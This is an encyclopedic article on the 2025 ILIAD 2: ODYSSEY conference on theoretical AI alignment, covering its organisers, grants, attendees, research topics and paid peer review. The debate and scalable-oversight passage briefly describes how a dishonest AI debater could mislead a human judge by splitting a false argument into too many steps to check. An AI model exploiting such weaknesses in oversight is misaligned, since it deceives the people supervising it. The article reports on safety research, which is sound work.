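# ILIAD 2: ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference on theoretical AI alignment

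## What was ODYSSEY, who ran it and who was expected to attend?

ILIAD 2: ODYSSEY, or ODYSSEY for short, was a conference on mathematical approaches to AI alignment, held in Berkeley, California, from 25 to 29 August 2025. Its organisers planned for more than a hundred participants. It was the second conference in a series that began in 2024. Iliad, the organisation behind the series, named the first two conferences after Homer's *Iliad* and *Odyssey*, and the 2026 edition after Virgil's *Aeneid*. "Iliad" is not an acronym, although the organisers often write it in capitals.

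AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is hard partly because developers do not write a modern system's goals into it directly. Training adjusts a very large number of parameters until the system scores well on some measure, which it can do without having learned what its developers had in mind. Much research on the problem is empirical, with researchers trying a remedy on an existing model and measuring whether its behaviour improves. Theoretical alignment relies more on mathematics and concepts than on experiments with current models. A theorist might ask what it means for a system to have a goal, or when a property that holds during training will also hold afterwards. Theorists hope to find definitions and theorems that apply to systems nobody has built yet, though the assumptions behind a theorem may fit no real system.

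Much of this work developed outside universities. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, write that much of the early research took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a community blog and discussion forum about rationality. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in March 2009, using his posts from an older group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, as its first content. The Alignment Forum is a companion site for technical work on alignment. On both sites, researchers publish when they like and readers reply in public comments, so a result can reach readers within hours, but nobody is required to check it.

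Far more alignment and safety research now happens at machine-learning conferences and inside AI companies than before, and Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel describe it as heavily slanted toward near-term concerns and questions that experiments can settle. They accept that there are good reasons for this, since capable models now exist to test ideas on and to guide theory. But they complain that abstract and long-term work still has no good venue among academic journals and conferences, and that academics and alignment researchers think poorly of each other. Some academics regard alignment research as sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers regard academia as slow, incremental and too attached to credentials. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel find substantial truth in many of these criticisms. Their remedy was to hold a conference and follow it with a journal,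 which they argue helped fields such as game theory and cybernetics to form. As organisers of such a venue, they have an interest in this diagnosis, and they do not develop the historical comparison in detail.

### Dates, place and admission

Applications opened on 3 April 2025 with *Announcing ILIAD2: ODYSSEY* (ILIAD, 2025) and closed on 1 June, twelve weeks before the conference. Tickets were free, but everyone had to apply. The organisers offered need-based help with travel and accommodation, but warned that they might not be able to support everyone who asked. With no ticket income, the conference depended on donors to cover its costs.

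ODYSSEY took place on 25–29 August 2025 in Berkeley, according to a copy of the conference homepage from 20 March 2026. By then the organisers had put most of the text into the past tense, which is good evidence that the event went ahead on the planned dates. The copy survives in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*. Longterm Wiki's own summary, above the copy, wrongly expands ILIAD as "Interagency Leaders in AI and Defense", which has no basis in the homepage.

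The homepage describes ODYSSEY as having been "a 100+ person conference", but this figure seems to come from the original plan rather than a count of attendees. The wording is the same as in April except for the verb. The page also has other text left over from before the event, including an encouragement to apply for anyone interested in mathematical approaches to alignment, a few lines above the notice that applications had closed.

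In April ILIAD announced that the venue would be Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley whose owner, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs LessWrong. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel repeated this on 28 April, but the later homepage gives only "Berkeley, California". ODYSSEY very probably met at Lighthaven, since nothing points to a change of venue and ILIAD's announcement of the 2026 edition again gives Lighthaven as the location.

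ODYSSEY was an unconference, which means that participants propose and lead the sessions themselves. At an ordinary academic conference a committee chooses the speakers months ahead, but at an unconference attendees fill much of the timetable by claiming a room and an hour for a talk, a tutorial or a discussion of an open problem. The homepage also describes the event as multi-track, so several sessions ran at the same time and attendees chose between them. ILIAD justified the format as the best way to "release the latent creative energies in everyone attending". The format also suits a young field because a committee can only choose among topics it already knows about. However, it leaves outsiders with less information about what happened, since a list of topics published in April could only predict the sessions, and confirming them would take a record made during the week.

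Part of the programme was to be selected in advance, as the organisers promised a featured talk to anyone whose paper had provisionally passed peer review for the conference's *Proceedings*. For a sense of the rest, they referred applicants to the previous year's schedule.

### The organisers

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and a LessWrong user named "windows" signed the April announcement. Neither the announcement nor the surviving homepage text lists organisers or a programme committee, and the contact for questions was a shared Gmail address. Gietelink Oldenziel is the only person the sources link to ODYSSEY by full name from the start. Later in April, he and Jess Riedel wrote about the *Proceedings*, both using "we" for the people who had run the first issue and were preparing the next. Riedel was therefore an organiser of the *Proceedings*, but it is less clear whether Riedel also helped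 to run the conference.

On 5 December 2025, David Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel, "windows" and Matthias Dellago opened applications for *Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, a meeting of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025). Gietelink Oldenziel and "windows" had also signed the ODYSSEY announcement eight months earlier. This suggests some continuity in the group, but it does not establish that Udell or Dellago worked on ODYSSEY.

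The organisation is better documented after the conference than before it. A prototype website from September 2025, on Udell's personal pages, describes The Iliad Project as a scientific non-profit for foundational research in alignment theory and the organiser of the Iliad conference series. Iliad also calls itself a nonprofit in a 2026 hiring notice. By then it was also running a course and a fellowship, supporting new research organisations and an academic journal, and employing its own researchers, with what it called a small and quickly growing team. Neither text gives a founding date, so it is uncertain whether Iliad was already a legal entity when ODYSSEY was announced or still a project of a few people under a common name. This matters for the funding because the known money went to another recipient.

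### The money

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded the conference. By 24 July 2025, a month before the conference, it had published a $200,000 grant to an organisation named Epistea under the title "AI Safety Conference". That entry doesn't mention ODYSSEY. The link comes from a later record, updated in September 2025, which lists two grants for ODYSSEY totalling $326,630. If the July grant was one of them, the other was $126,630.

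Epistea is a nonprofit in Prague. Its only documented link to the conference is its name on the grant. It may have acted as a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers a grant for a project with no legal body of its own. This arrangement is common and would explain why the recipient was not Iliad. But it is equally possible that Epistea did some of the practical work.

Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", its heading for efforts to bring people into a field and equip them. Most AI safety research on the same list falls under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", including a $1,650,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin for work on AI safety and computational complexity theory, a subject close to ODYSSEY's own. The conference received $200,000, about an eighth of that amount. This was more than the grants for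 two other events on the list, which were $50,000 for a conference of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, and $165,000 for a summer programme on transformative AI at Stanford.

The two grants total $326,630, or about $3,270 for each of 100 participants, which is roughly $650 per day of the conference. The organisers planned for more than 100 people, so the amount per person would be lower if attendance met the plan. At 130 participants it would be about $2,510. The conference may have cost more than the two grants provided, because other donors may have contributed. Judging by the April texts, the budget was probably not yet firm. Besides the warning about travel support, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel made the size of their planned payments to peer reviewers depend on the funds available.

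### The expected attendees

The organisers published two lists of "confirmed attendees". ILIAD's April announcement lists six people, and Longterm Wiki's copy of the homepage lists fourteen, several with affiliations.

| Name | Affiliation on the homepage | April announcement | Later homepage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | – | yes | no |
| James Crutchfield | – | yes | no |
| Daniel Murfet | University of Melbourne | yes | yes |
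| Jesse Hoogland | Timaeus | yes | yes |
| Adam Shai | Simplex | yes | yes |
| Jacob Hilton | ARC | yes | yes |
| Paul Riechers | Simplex | no | yes |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Goodfire | no | yes |
| Andrew Critch | Notadoctor.ai | no | yes |
| Simon DeDeo | Carnegie Mellon, Santa Fe Institute | no | yes |
| John Wentworth | none | no | yes |
| Richard Ngo | none | no | yes |
| Anders Sandberg | none | no | yes |
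| Daniel Polani | none | no | yes |
| Adam Goldstein | none | no | yes |
| Emmett Shear | none | no | yes |

The six people named in April are part of the mathematical core of the field. Garrabrant is a mathematician known for his work at MIRI on how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty about logic. Crutchfield, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, is a founder of computational mechanics, the study of what a system must store about the past to predict the future. Shai applies that theory to neural networks at Simplex, a research organisation he founded with Riechers. Murfet, a mathematician, and Hoogland, who leads the nonprofit Timaeus, work on singular learning theory, which describes how models learn when many parameter settings give the same function. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what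 neural networks do.

The homepage lists four of the six again and adds ten people from a wider range of backgrounds. Bushnaq comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Wentworth is an independent alignment researcher and a prolific author on LessWrong, and Ngo formerly worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Others had made their careers largely outside alignment research. DeDeo studies social and cognitive systems, Polani is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Hertfordshire, and Shear co-founded the streaming service Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI in 2023. If most of them came, ODYSSEY brought together several of the groups whose separation Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel had lamented.

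The homepage lists do not establish who attended. Garrabrant and Crutchfield are missing from the longer list, and the organisers gave no reason. The two may have withdrawn, or the organisers may have changed their selection of names. They could still have attended, since the homepage named only fourteen people for a conference of 100 or more. Some of the people it named may not have come. After the event, the organisers only partly updated the tenses in the text and kept the heading "Confirmed Attendees", and someone who confirmed in spring or summer could have dropped out by late August.

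The two lists also don't identify speakers. They give no talk title or session for any of the sixteen names, and at an unconference a well-known participant may lead several sessions or none. A timetable, recordings, slides and participants' accounts would show who spoke and on what, but they seem to be missing from the public record. The past-tense version of the homepage has a link at the top to the papers submitted for the *Proceedings*. Only people whose papers were provisionally accepted were promised a talk.

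## What research was on the programme?

ILIAD's April announcement names six topics, followed by "and more". Four are areas of theory: singular learning theory, computational mechanics, agent foundations and causal incentives. The last two, debate and scalable oversight, are about supervising AI systems. The list describes the intended scope of the ILIAD conferences in general, not which sessions took place, and the organisers seem to reuse it. It appears unchanged in Longterm Wiki's copy of the homepage, which dates from after the event, and almost word for word in *Announcing ILIAD 2026*. The safest guess is that there were sessions on singular learning theory, computational mechanics and agent foundations, because the organisers had announced leading researchers in all three as confirmed attendees.

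### Singular learning theory

Many settings of a neural network's parameters can fit the same training data equally well but give different answers on new inputs. Singular learning theory (SLT) is the study of which of these settings learning favours. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with probability spread over all possible settings (the prior) and then shifts it toward the settings that predicted the data well (the posterior). Its main tool is algebraic geometry. In classical statistics the best setting is usually a single point, but in a neural network the best settings form curves and surfaces, which may cross. These crossings are examples of the singularities in the theory's name.

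The central approximation applies to a region of settings around one solution:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

F is the region's free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that its settings give to the data, weighted by the prior. The posterior favours the region with the lowest F. n is the number of training examples, and the loss L is the average error per example at the region's best setting. The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the parameters must be set. The volume of settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε to the power λ. Halving ε divides that volume by about 32 when λ is 5, and by about a billion when λ is 30.

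In a classical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but in a singular model it can be much lower. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of the loss a²b², where a and b are the parameters. This loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so good settings are plentiful and λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

Suppose solution A has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, while solution B has L = 0.09 and λ = 30. B fits the data better but needs much more precise parameters. With natural logarithms, the free energies are as follows.

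| Training examples (n) | F for A | F for B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 297.2 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,176.3 | A |
| 25,350 | 2,585.7 | 2,585.7 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,345.4 | B |

B becomes preferred only above roughly 25,000 examples, when its advantage in fit, 0.01n, exceeds its penalty for precision, 25 log n. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment. Here B is the behaviour the developers intended, with its exceptions and fine distinctions, and A is a shortcut that agrees with it on most of the training data. Even if B fits the data best, a learner with too few examples will settle on A. Hoogland and Murfet, both announced attendees of ODYSSEY, co-wrote the paper, as did the organiser Gietelink Oldenziel.

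The formula assumes that the learner is Bayesian, that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source, and that the loss meets certain smoothness and variance conditions. It also applies to very large n and leaves out smaller terms. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that these terms may matter, and describes the learning coefficient as a starting point, not a complete account. In the example above, a constant difference of 50 in A's favour would move the crossover from about 25,000 examples to about 31,000. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the more serious concern that, in networks with very many parameters, the error at realistic amounts of data could be exponentially large.

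Developers, however, train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian learning. Gradient descent starts from one setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss. The posterior covers all settings, but gradient descent follows a single path and may never come near the region with the lowest free energy. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts where that path ends.

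There is some evidence that it does. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Liam Carroll and others on small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. During training, the networks first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised, much as the formula would suggest if training steps played the role of examples. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's *Almost Bayesian* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, the late stage of gradient descent resembles a posterior adjusted for how easily training can reach each region. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that a noisy version of gradient descent drifts toward more singular regions. These results narrow the gap, but the theorem in *Almost Bayesian* depends on training reaching a steady state, which it may not do,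 and the Langevin result concerns a simplified process.

Another dispute is about what λ means. The LessWrong post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes a model with 15 parameters for which a low λ does not correspond to an intuitively simple function. It concludes that the theory cannot by itself explain why neural networks generalise well. A defender of SLT largely agreed in the comments, writing that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters *can* generalise, but not why neural networks in particular usually do. The commenter saw the theory's value in studying sudden changes during training and the structures that form inside a network.

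In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a recent paper in that direction, Gordon, Baker, Murfet and colleagues slightly changed the mix of text that a small language model is scored on and measured how its components responded. They grouped the responses into 510 interpretable clusters, such as grammatical patterns and pieces of computer code. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a more established method, find in the same model. This agreement is encouraging, but it is unclear whether the other half are new discoveries or artefacts.

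### Computational mechanics

Computational mechanics, the study of what prediction requires a system to store, starts from the data instead of the network. Its standard model of a data source is the hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who knows all the rules of the process still has to work out which state it is in. The best the observer can do is to hold a belief, meaning a list of probabilities with one entry for each hidden state. After each new symbol x, the belief η changes to

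η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of probabilities. The entry in row i and column j is the chance that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A simple process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who arrives midway gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 0, it was either the fixed 0 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came out as 0 (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). Dividing each by their total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the fixed 1 comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the second symbol is also 0, the observer knows that a 1 will follow.

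*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol comes to hold such beliefs. Riechers and Gietelink Oldenziel were co-authors, and the "Computational Mechanics" link on the ODYSSEY homepage leads to a post about this experiment. The researchers trained a small four-layer transformer on a process with three hidden states and three symbols. They chose this process because its correct beliefs, plotted as points in a triangle, form an intricate fractal that is unlikely to appear by chance. They then recorded the 64 numbers that represent each position in the network's last layer and fitted a linear map from those numbers to the correct beliefs.

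The fractal appeared, and it was still there when the researchers fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. It vanished when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. In a second process, many different beliefs led to the same prediction for the next symbol, so a network could have made that prediction without representing the differences between them. The network still represented those differences. Distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). In this case the beliefs were spread across several layers, and no single layer held them all.

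The 2024 experiment was limited to processes with at most five hidden states, and the researchers had not tested whether the network used the beliefs it represented. They also pointed out that for natural language, a full list of probabilities would be longer than the list of numbers in any layer.

Later work has partly addressed each of these limits. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer computes a belief. The formula above processes the symbols one by one, but a transformer processes them in parallel. They found that it adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, giving less weight to distant ones, and that a later step turns the sum into something close to the correct belief. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) offers a way around the shortage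 of space. If a process consists of independent parts, a network can store a separate belief about each. For ten parts with two states each, that takes 10 numbers instead of about a thousand.

Two studies from 2026 moved closer to real language models. In one of them, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its choice of words. A smaller model trained from scratch on this text tracked the variable only moderately well (R² = 0.49). A control model that had not learned the order of the states reached 0.41, so most of the smaller model's score did not depend on knowing that order.

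In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), again including Shai and Riechers, gave six existing language models long sequences of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. Without further training, the language models developed internal representations from which a linear map recovered the correct beliefs, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced one belief with another, the model's predictions shifted to match, which suggests that the models use these representations. However, the researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well, and they acknowledge that a linear map can find apparent structure that a network does not encode.

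This approach is attractive for alignment because it lets researchers know in advance what to look for inside a model. If it also worked for richer data, they could check what a system represents as true without relying on its output.

### Agents and their incentives

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, decide and cooperate. It matters for alignment because nobody can prove that a system has safe goals without first defining a goal. Its tools come mainly from logic, probability and decision theory. Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, an approach to uncertainty about logic that treats each unproved mathematical statement as a share whose price is a reasoner's confidence in it. They required that no trader with limited computing time could make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount, and constructed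 an algorithm that meets this requirement. Critch, another announced attendee, studied programs that can read each other's source code, and published a theorem on when they will cooperate even though each would gain by betraying the other. Levine reports that in 2026 an AI model found a gap in the published proof. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and a version of it now has a computer-checked proof.

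Research on causal incentives studies what an agent can gain by influencing or knowing about the things around it. Its main tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what, with separate symbols for chance events, the agent's decisions and the outcomes that determine its score. A designer could use one to check whether a news recommender scored on clicks would benefit from changing its users' opinions. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment, an outsider can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments for a patient. The experimenter varies the probability of a hidden condition, notes where the agent switches treatment, and infers the agent's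 estimates of how effective each treatment is. The theorem requires the experimenter to know what the agent is trying to achieve, which is often uncertain in alignment. In 2025 Richens, Everitt and David Abel proved a related result for agents that pursue goals in many steps.

### Debate and the work of ARC

The last two topics on the list overlap. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check directly, and debate is one proposed solution. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, since the honest side needs only one flaw that the judge can verify. Researchers study debate mainly with complexity theory, which shows how hard a question a judge with limited time can settle if both sides argue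 perfectly. A known weakness is that a dishonest debater can break a false argument into so many steps that the honest one cannot find the error in a reasonable time. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof assumes that the answer does not depend too heavily on small errors in the debaters' estimates.

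Hilton's work at ARC does not fit neatly under any of the six labels. ARC wants to explain neural networks precisely enough to estimate their behaviour without running them on many inputs. One use would be to estimate the probability of a disastrous output too rare to show up in testing. Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared methods for this on small language models. Both of their approaches beat ordinary random sampling. The better one searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output. The other, which is closer to ARC's theoretical aim, extrapolated from the network's internal activity.

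### The distance from practice

Researchers in all these areas define a general object, such as a belief or an agent, and prove what must be true of it under ideal conditions, such as a perfectly Bayesian learner, an agent whose choices an outsider can observe without limit, or debaters who argue flawlessly. Real systems meet none of these conditions exactly, so the main objection is that the theory may never apply to the systems companies are building. Developers made today's models largely by trial and error. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, as an argument against their own position, that machine learning has advanced with almost no theory of how a network's structure affects its behaviour, so practical alignment methods may continue to suffice too. A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* who was generally sympathetic to SLT also urged researchers to rely more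 on experiments, because the competing theories fail to account for the messy behaviour of even very simple networks.

The practitioners' best reply is that two networks can perform equally well on every test and still work differently inside, so they may behave differently in situations the tests did not cover. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that testing alone therefore cannot provide assurance about powerful systems in new conditions. They add a historical parallel, which Hoogland (2025) repeated in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, published less than three weeks after ODYSSEY. Engineers built the first steam engines by tinkering, but fatal accidents followed as they raised pressures and temperatures, and making engines safe came to require thermodynamics.

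The argument about testing is stronger than the parallel with steam engines, which shows that some theory may become necessary, but not that it will be one on ODYSSEY's list. Computational mechanics provides better evidence. One of its predictions, first confirmed in a tiny network in 2024, held two years later in general-purpose language models. But those models were predicting strings of letters from artificial processes, which is still far from knowing what a capable system is trying to do.

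## How were papers submitted and reviewed?

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel intended the *Proceedings*, the reviewed collection of papers attached to each conference, to be the venue that theoretical work lacked. In April 2025 they reported that academics and alignment researchers had complaints about each other, including sloppiness and slowness. Some academics also thought that alignment researchers ignored the strongest criticism of their work and lapsed into hubris. Some alignment researchers thought that academics avoided the hard problems, rarely criticised misleading work in public and could not abandon failed approaches.

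The organisers hoped to combine the strengths of journals and internet forums. A journal editor can get an expert to closely read a paper that might otherwise go unread, but this takes months, and the public usually learns only that the paper passed. Forum feedback is much faster, but some posts get little of it. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel treated researchers' time as the scarce resource, so they wanted to match reviewers to papers they understood and give later readers some benefit from the reviewers' work.

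### The first issue

The first issue did poorly by that standard. It contained nine workshop papers from ILIAD 2024 and came out in April 2025, about eight months after the conference. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel called the delay "silly" and set a two-month maximum for future issues. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the organisers assigned at random. This gave each paper about two reviews without any need to recruit reviewers, but people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also lacked experience, had other priorities and found it hard to apply a consistent standard. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and considered the overall quality good.

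More established venues also struggle to match reviewers to papers. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave this difficulty as a reason for replacing its single yearly deadline with year-round submissions. When editors assign all the reviewers at once, they end up choosing people for their availability, not necessarily their expertise.

### The plan for ODYSSEY

The organisers set a soft deadline of 25 June 2025. To save authors time, they took submissions in any format and planned to typeset only the accepted papers. Trying an unproven venue was also less risky because authors could publish the same work elsewhere, before or after, as long as they disclosed it and did not have it under review at another journal at the same time.

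Manuscripts were to be public during review on OpenReview, a website for managing peer review. Anyone could send an unsolicited review to the editor, who would include it if it was constructive. This was the main remedy for the random assignment of reviewers in the first issue, since people who choose a paper are more likely to know its subject. The organisers also asked readers to recommend reviewers.

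Reviewers would start out anonymous. After submitting a first report, each would see the other reports on the same paper and the author's responses. Reviewers could then correct one another's mistakes, which might also have made standards more consistent. The discussion would stay private to encourage honesty, though this would prevent readers from checking whether the reviewers were fair or careful.

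The reviewer abstract was meant to make up for some of that loss. The editor would ask one reviewer of each accepted paper to write the summary they wished they had read beforehand, and print it beside the authors' abstract. Authors had to accept the text, and any of the reviewers could sign it. Authors and reviewers would release their work under a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone reuse it with credit. Both measures made the results of review more useful to other researchers, though neither addressed a particular failure of the first issue.

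The deadline was exactly two months before the conference opened on 25 August, and the target for review was also two months. In practice the organisers had less time, because they had promised featured talks to authors whose papers had provisionally passed. They could keep that promise by basing decisions on the first reports and leaving revisions until later.

The plan did least to reduce the organisers' own workload. They avoided moderating public comments by not hosting any, but offered to typeset papers, mentor some authors and judge the quality of each review.

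A reader with the username "plex" asked them to at least link to places where the public could comment on a paper. Riedel replied that they might, if the author agreed, but they did not want to decide which online discussions deserved a reader's time. Another reader, Jonas Hallgren, asked about scope. He had a paper that combined game theory with percolation theory, the study of how connections spread through a network. He was also thinking of work on agency in large social systems and a taxonomy of definitions of "agent".

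Riedel welcomed all three. The organisers would ask whether a topic was worth studying and whether another venue could review it substantially better. The second test ruled out almost all interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models, because that field already had good journals. Riedel preferred an imperfect review to none for worthwhile work, and noted that reviewers could admit their uncertainty in the reviewer abstract. This policy risked repeating the first issue's problem of reviewers working outside their expertise.

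### Paying the reviewers

Reviewers of the first issue had to review because they had submitted papers themselves. For ODYSSEY, the organisers instead offered reviewers about $200 for a useful review, $400 for an exceptionally good one and another $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. Two useful reviews and an abstract would cost about $500 per paper. This assumes two reviewers per paper, as the April plan gave no number.

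The actual figure was higher, at about $850 per paper, made up of 2.5 reviews averaging $300 each and $100 for the reviewer abstract. It comes from *An Alignment Journal*, a post of 7 April 2026 in which Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues presented plans for the Alignment Journal, a successor to the *Proceedings*. The organisers owed this money but had not yet paid anyone seven months after the conference. In April 2025 they had described the *Proceedings* as having about 25 submissions. At that size, reviewing would cost at most about $21,000, or 6.5% of the two known grants for the conference.

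It is unclear whether the money improved the reviews. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to continue the discussion after the conference. The payments could explain this, since they depended on the review and the abstract rather than on quick replies, but the conference deadline could explain it equally well. According to the Alignment Journal post, the two effects are hard to separate. The organisers had not surveyed reviewers about the payments, and the first issue is a poor comparison because so much else had changed.

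Paying reviewers also carries risks. The organisers promised to pay for positive and negative reviews alike, which removes the most obvious reason to flatter a paper. But an editor decides which reviews are excellent, so reviewers may dispute the decision or suspect favouritism. The Alignment Journal post lists both problems and adds that outsiders might see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some of the best reviewers, including many government scientists and foreign students on education visas, may be unable to accept payment. The journal plans to let reviewers direct the money to a charity instead, but concedes that this is a much weaker incentive.

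### The papers

The submissions link on Longterm Wiki's copy of the homepage leads to OpenReview. The Alignment Journal post reproduces the abstracts of three papers accepted to the *Proceedings*, along with their reviewer abstracts. The post does not give the total number of submissions or acceptances, and there is no record of whether the authors gave their featured talks.

One of the three, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, is about very wide neural networks with random parameters. They proved when the outputs of such a network for different inputs are nearly independent, as if the network were a random function. The activation function, which is the rule each artificial neuron applies to its input, must be nonlinear and average zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. If the average isn't zero, the outputs for all inputs share a common component, which keeps them correlated. The common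 activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average of about 0.4, but subtracting that average fixes the problem.

Dunbar and Aaronson used the result to propose a version of a conjecture from ARC. Suppose a network has ten outputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative. A random function would make all ten negative for about one input in 1,024. If a network never did so, that would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something in its structure prevented it. The conjecture is that a short explanation always exists in such cases. If it is true, researchers could test a method for explaining networks by checking whether it finds that explanation. The anonymous reviewer called the theorem a "fairly straightforward extension of known results", but useful.

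Abram Demski's *Communication & Trust* belongs to agent foundations. An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the plan that looked best before it observed anything. Demski asked when such an agent would want to rewrite itself to decide differently. In the paper's framework, the agent can instead send advice to its later self. A problem is "fair", roughly, if it penalises an agent only for its pattern of decisions. Demski proved that in certain fair problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, and gave conditions under which this trust is justified.

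The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, thought the definition of fairness might matter more than the theorems, because researchers need an agreed set of fair problems to compare decision theories. But he warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. Demski designed the framework to prove results about UDT, which makes it less suitable for judging between UDT and its rivals.

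In *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*, Aryeh Brill studied how a model of limited size should divide its capacity between small circuits that each help with one task and larger ones that help with every task. A few tasks are very common and most are rare. Brill found that the best small models use only the specialised circuits. Above a certain size, a large share of capacity suddenly goes to general circuits, whose relative importance then declines. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, pointed out three limitations that Brill's abstract does not mention: nothing in Brill's model is learned, the paper does not explain the sudden change, and realistic values for the model's parameters are unknown.

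In these three cases the reviewer abstracts told readers more than acceptance alone would have, but the organisers picked them as illustrations, and the rest may be less informative. The organisers had feared that authors and reviewers would argue over the wording, but reported very little conflict. Some reviewers may have softened their criticism because authors had to accept the text, although Herrmann and Saurous were frank. Reviewers were instructed to describe specific weaknesses and avoid an overall verdict. The anonymous reviewer of Dunbar and Aaronson's paper came close to breaking this rule.

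### The Alignment Journal

In April 2025 the organisers had said they might start a journal if the second issue went well. Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced one in early 2026, in a first post also titled *An Alignment Journal*. They named the *Proceedings* as an earlier experiment and hoped to start taking submissions in April at the earliest. The journal began by inviting selected authors. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) opened it to everyone on 22 October 2026, in *The Alignment Journal*.

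Riedel and MacKinlay are the Alignment Journal's managing editors, but a board of eight senior editors, including Murfet, decides which papers to accept. Aaronson is one of seven advisers. According to the journal, its legal home is Principles of Intelligence, the parent organisation of the PIBBSS research fellowship. Iliad, which helps to run the journal, is another of that organisation's projects. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year, with additional funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

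The journal kept the paid reviews and reviewer abstracts, now called review summaries, and lets researchers nominate themselves to review a paper. In April it planned to pay far more than ODYSSEY had. A reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week saved and $300 for the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500, compared with $500 at ODYSSEY. The editors considered an average of $3,000 per paper reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs at least $50,000 to produce. The bonus for speed matters because the journal has no conference deadline to hurry reviewers, and it remained unclear after ODYSSEY whether money can hurry them instead.

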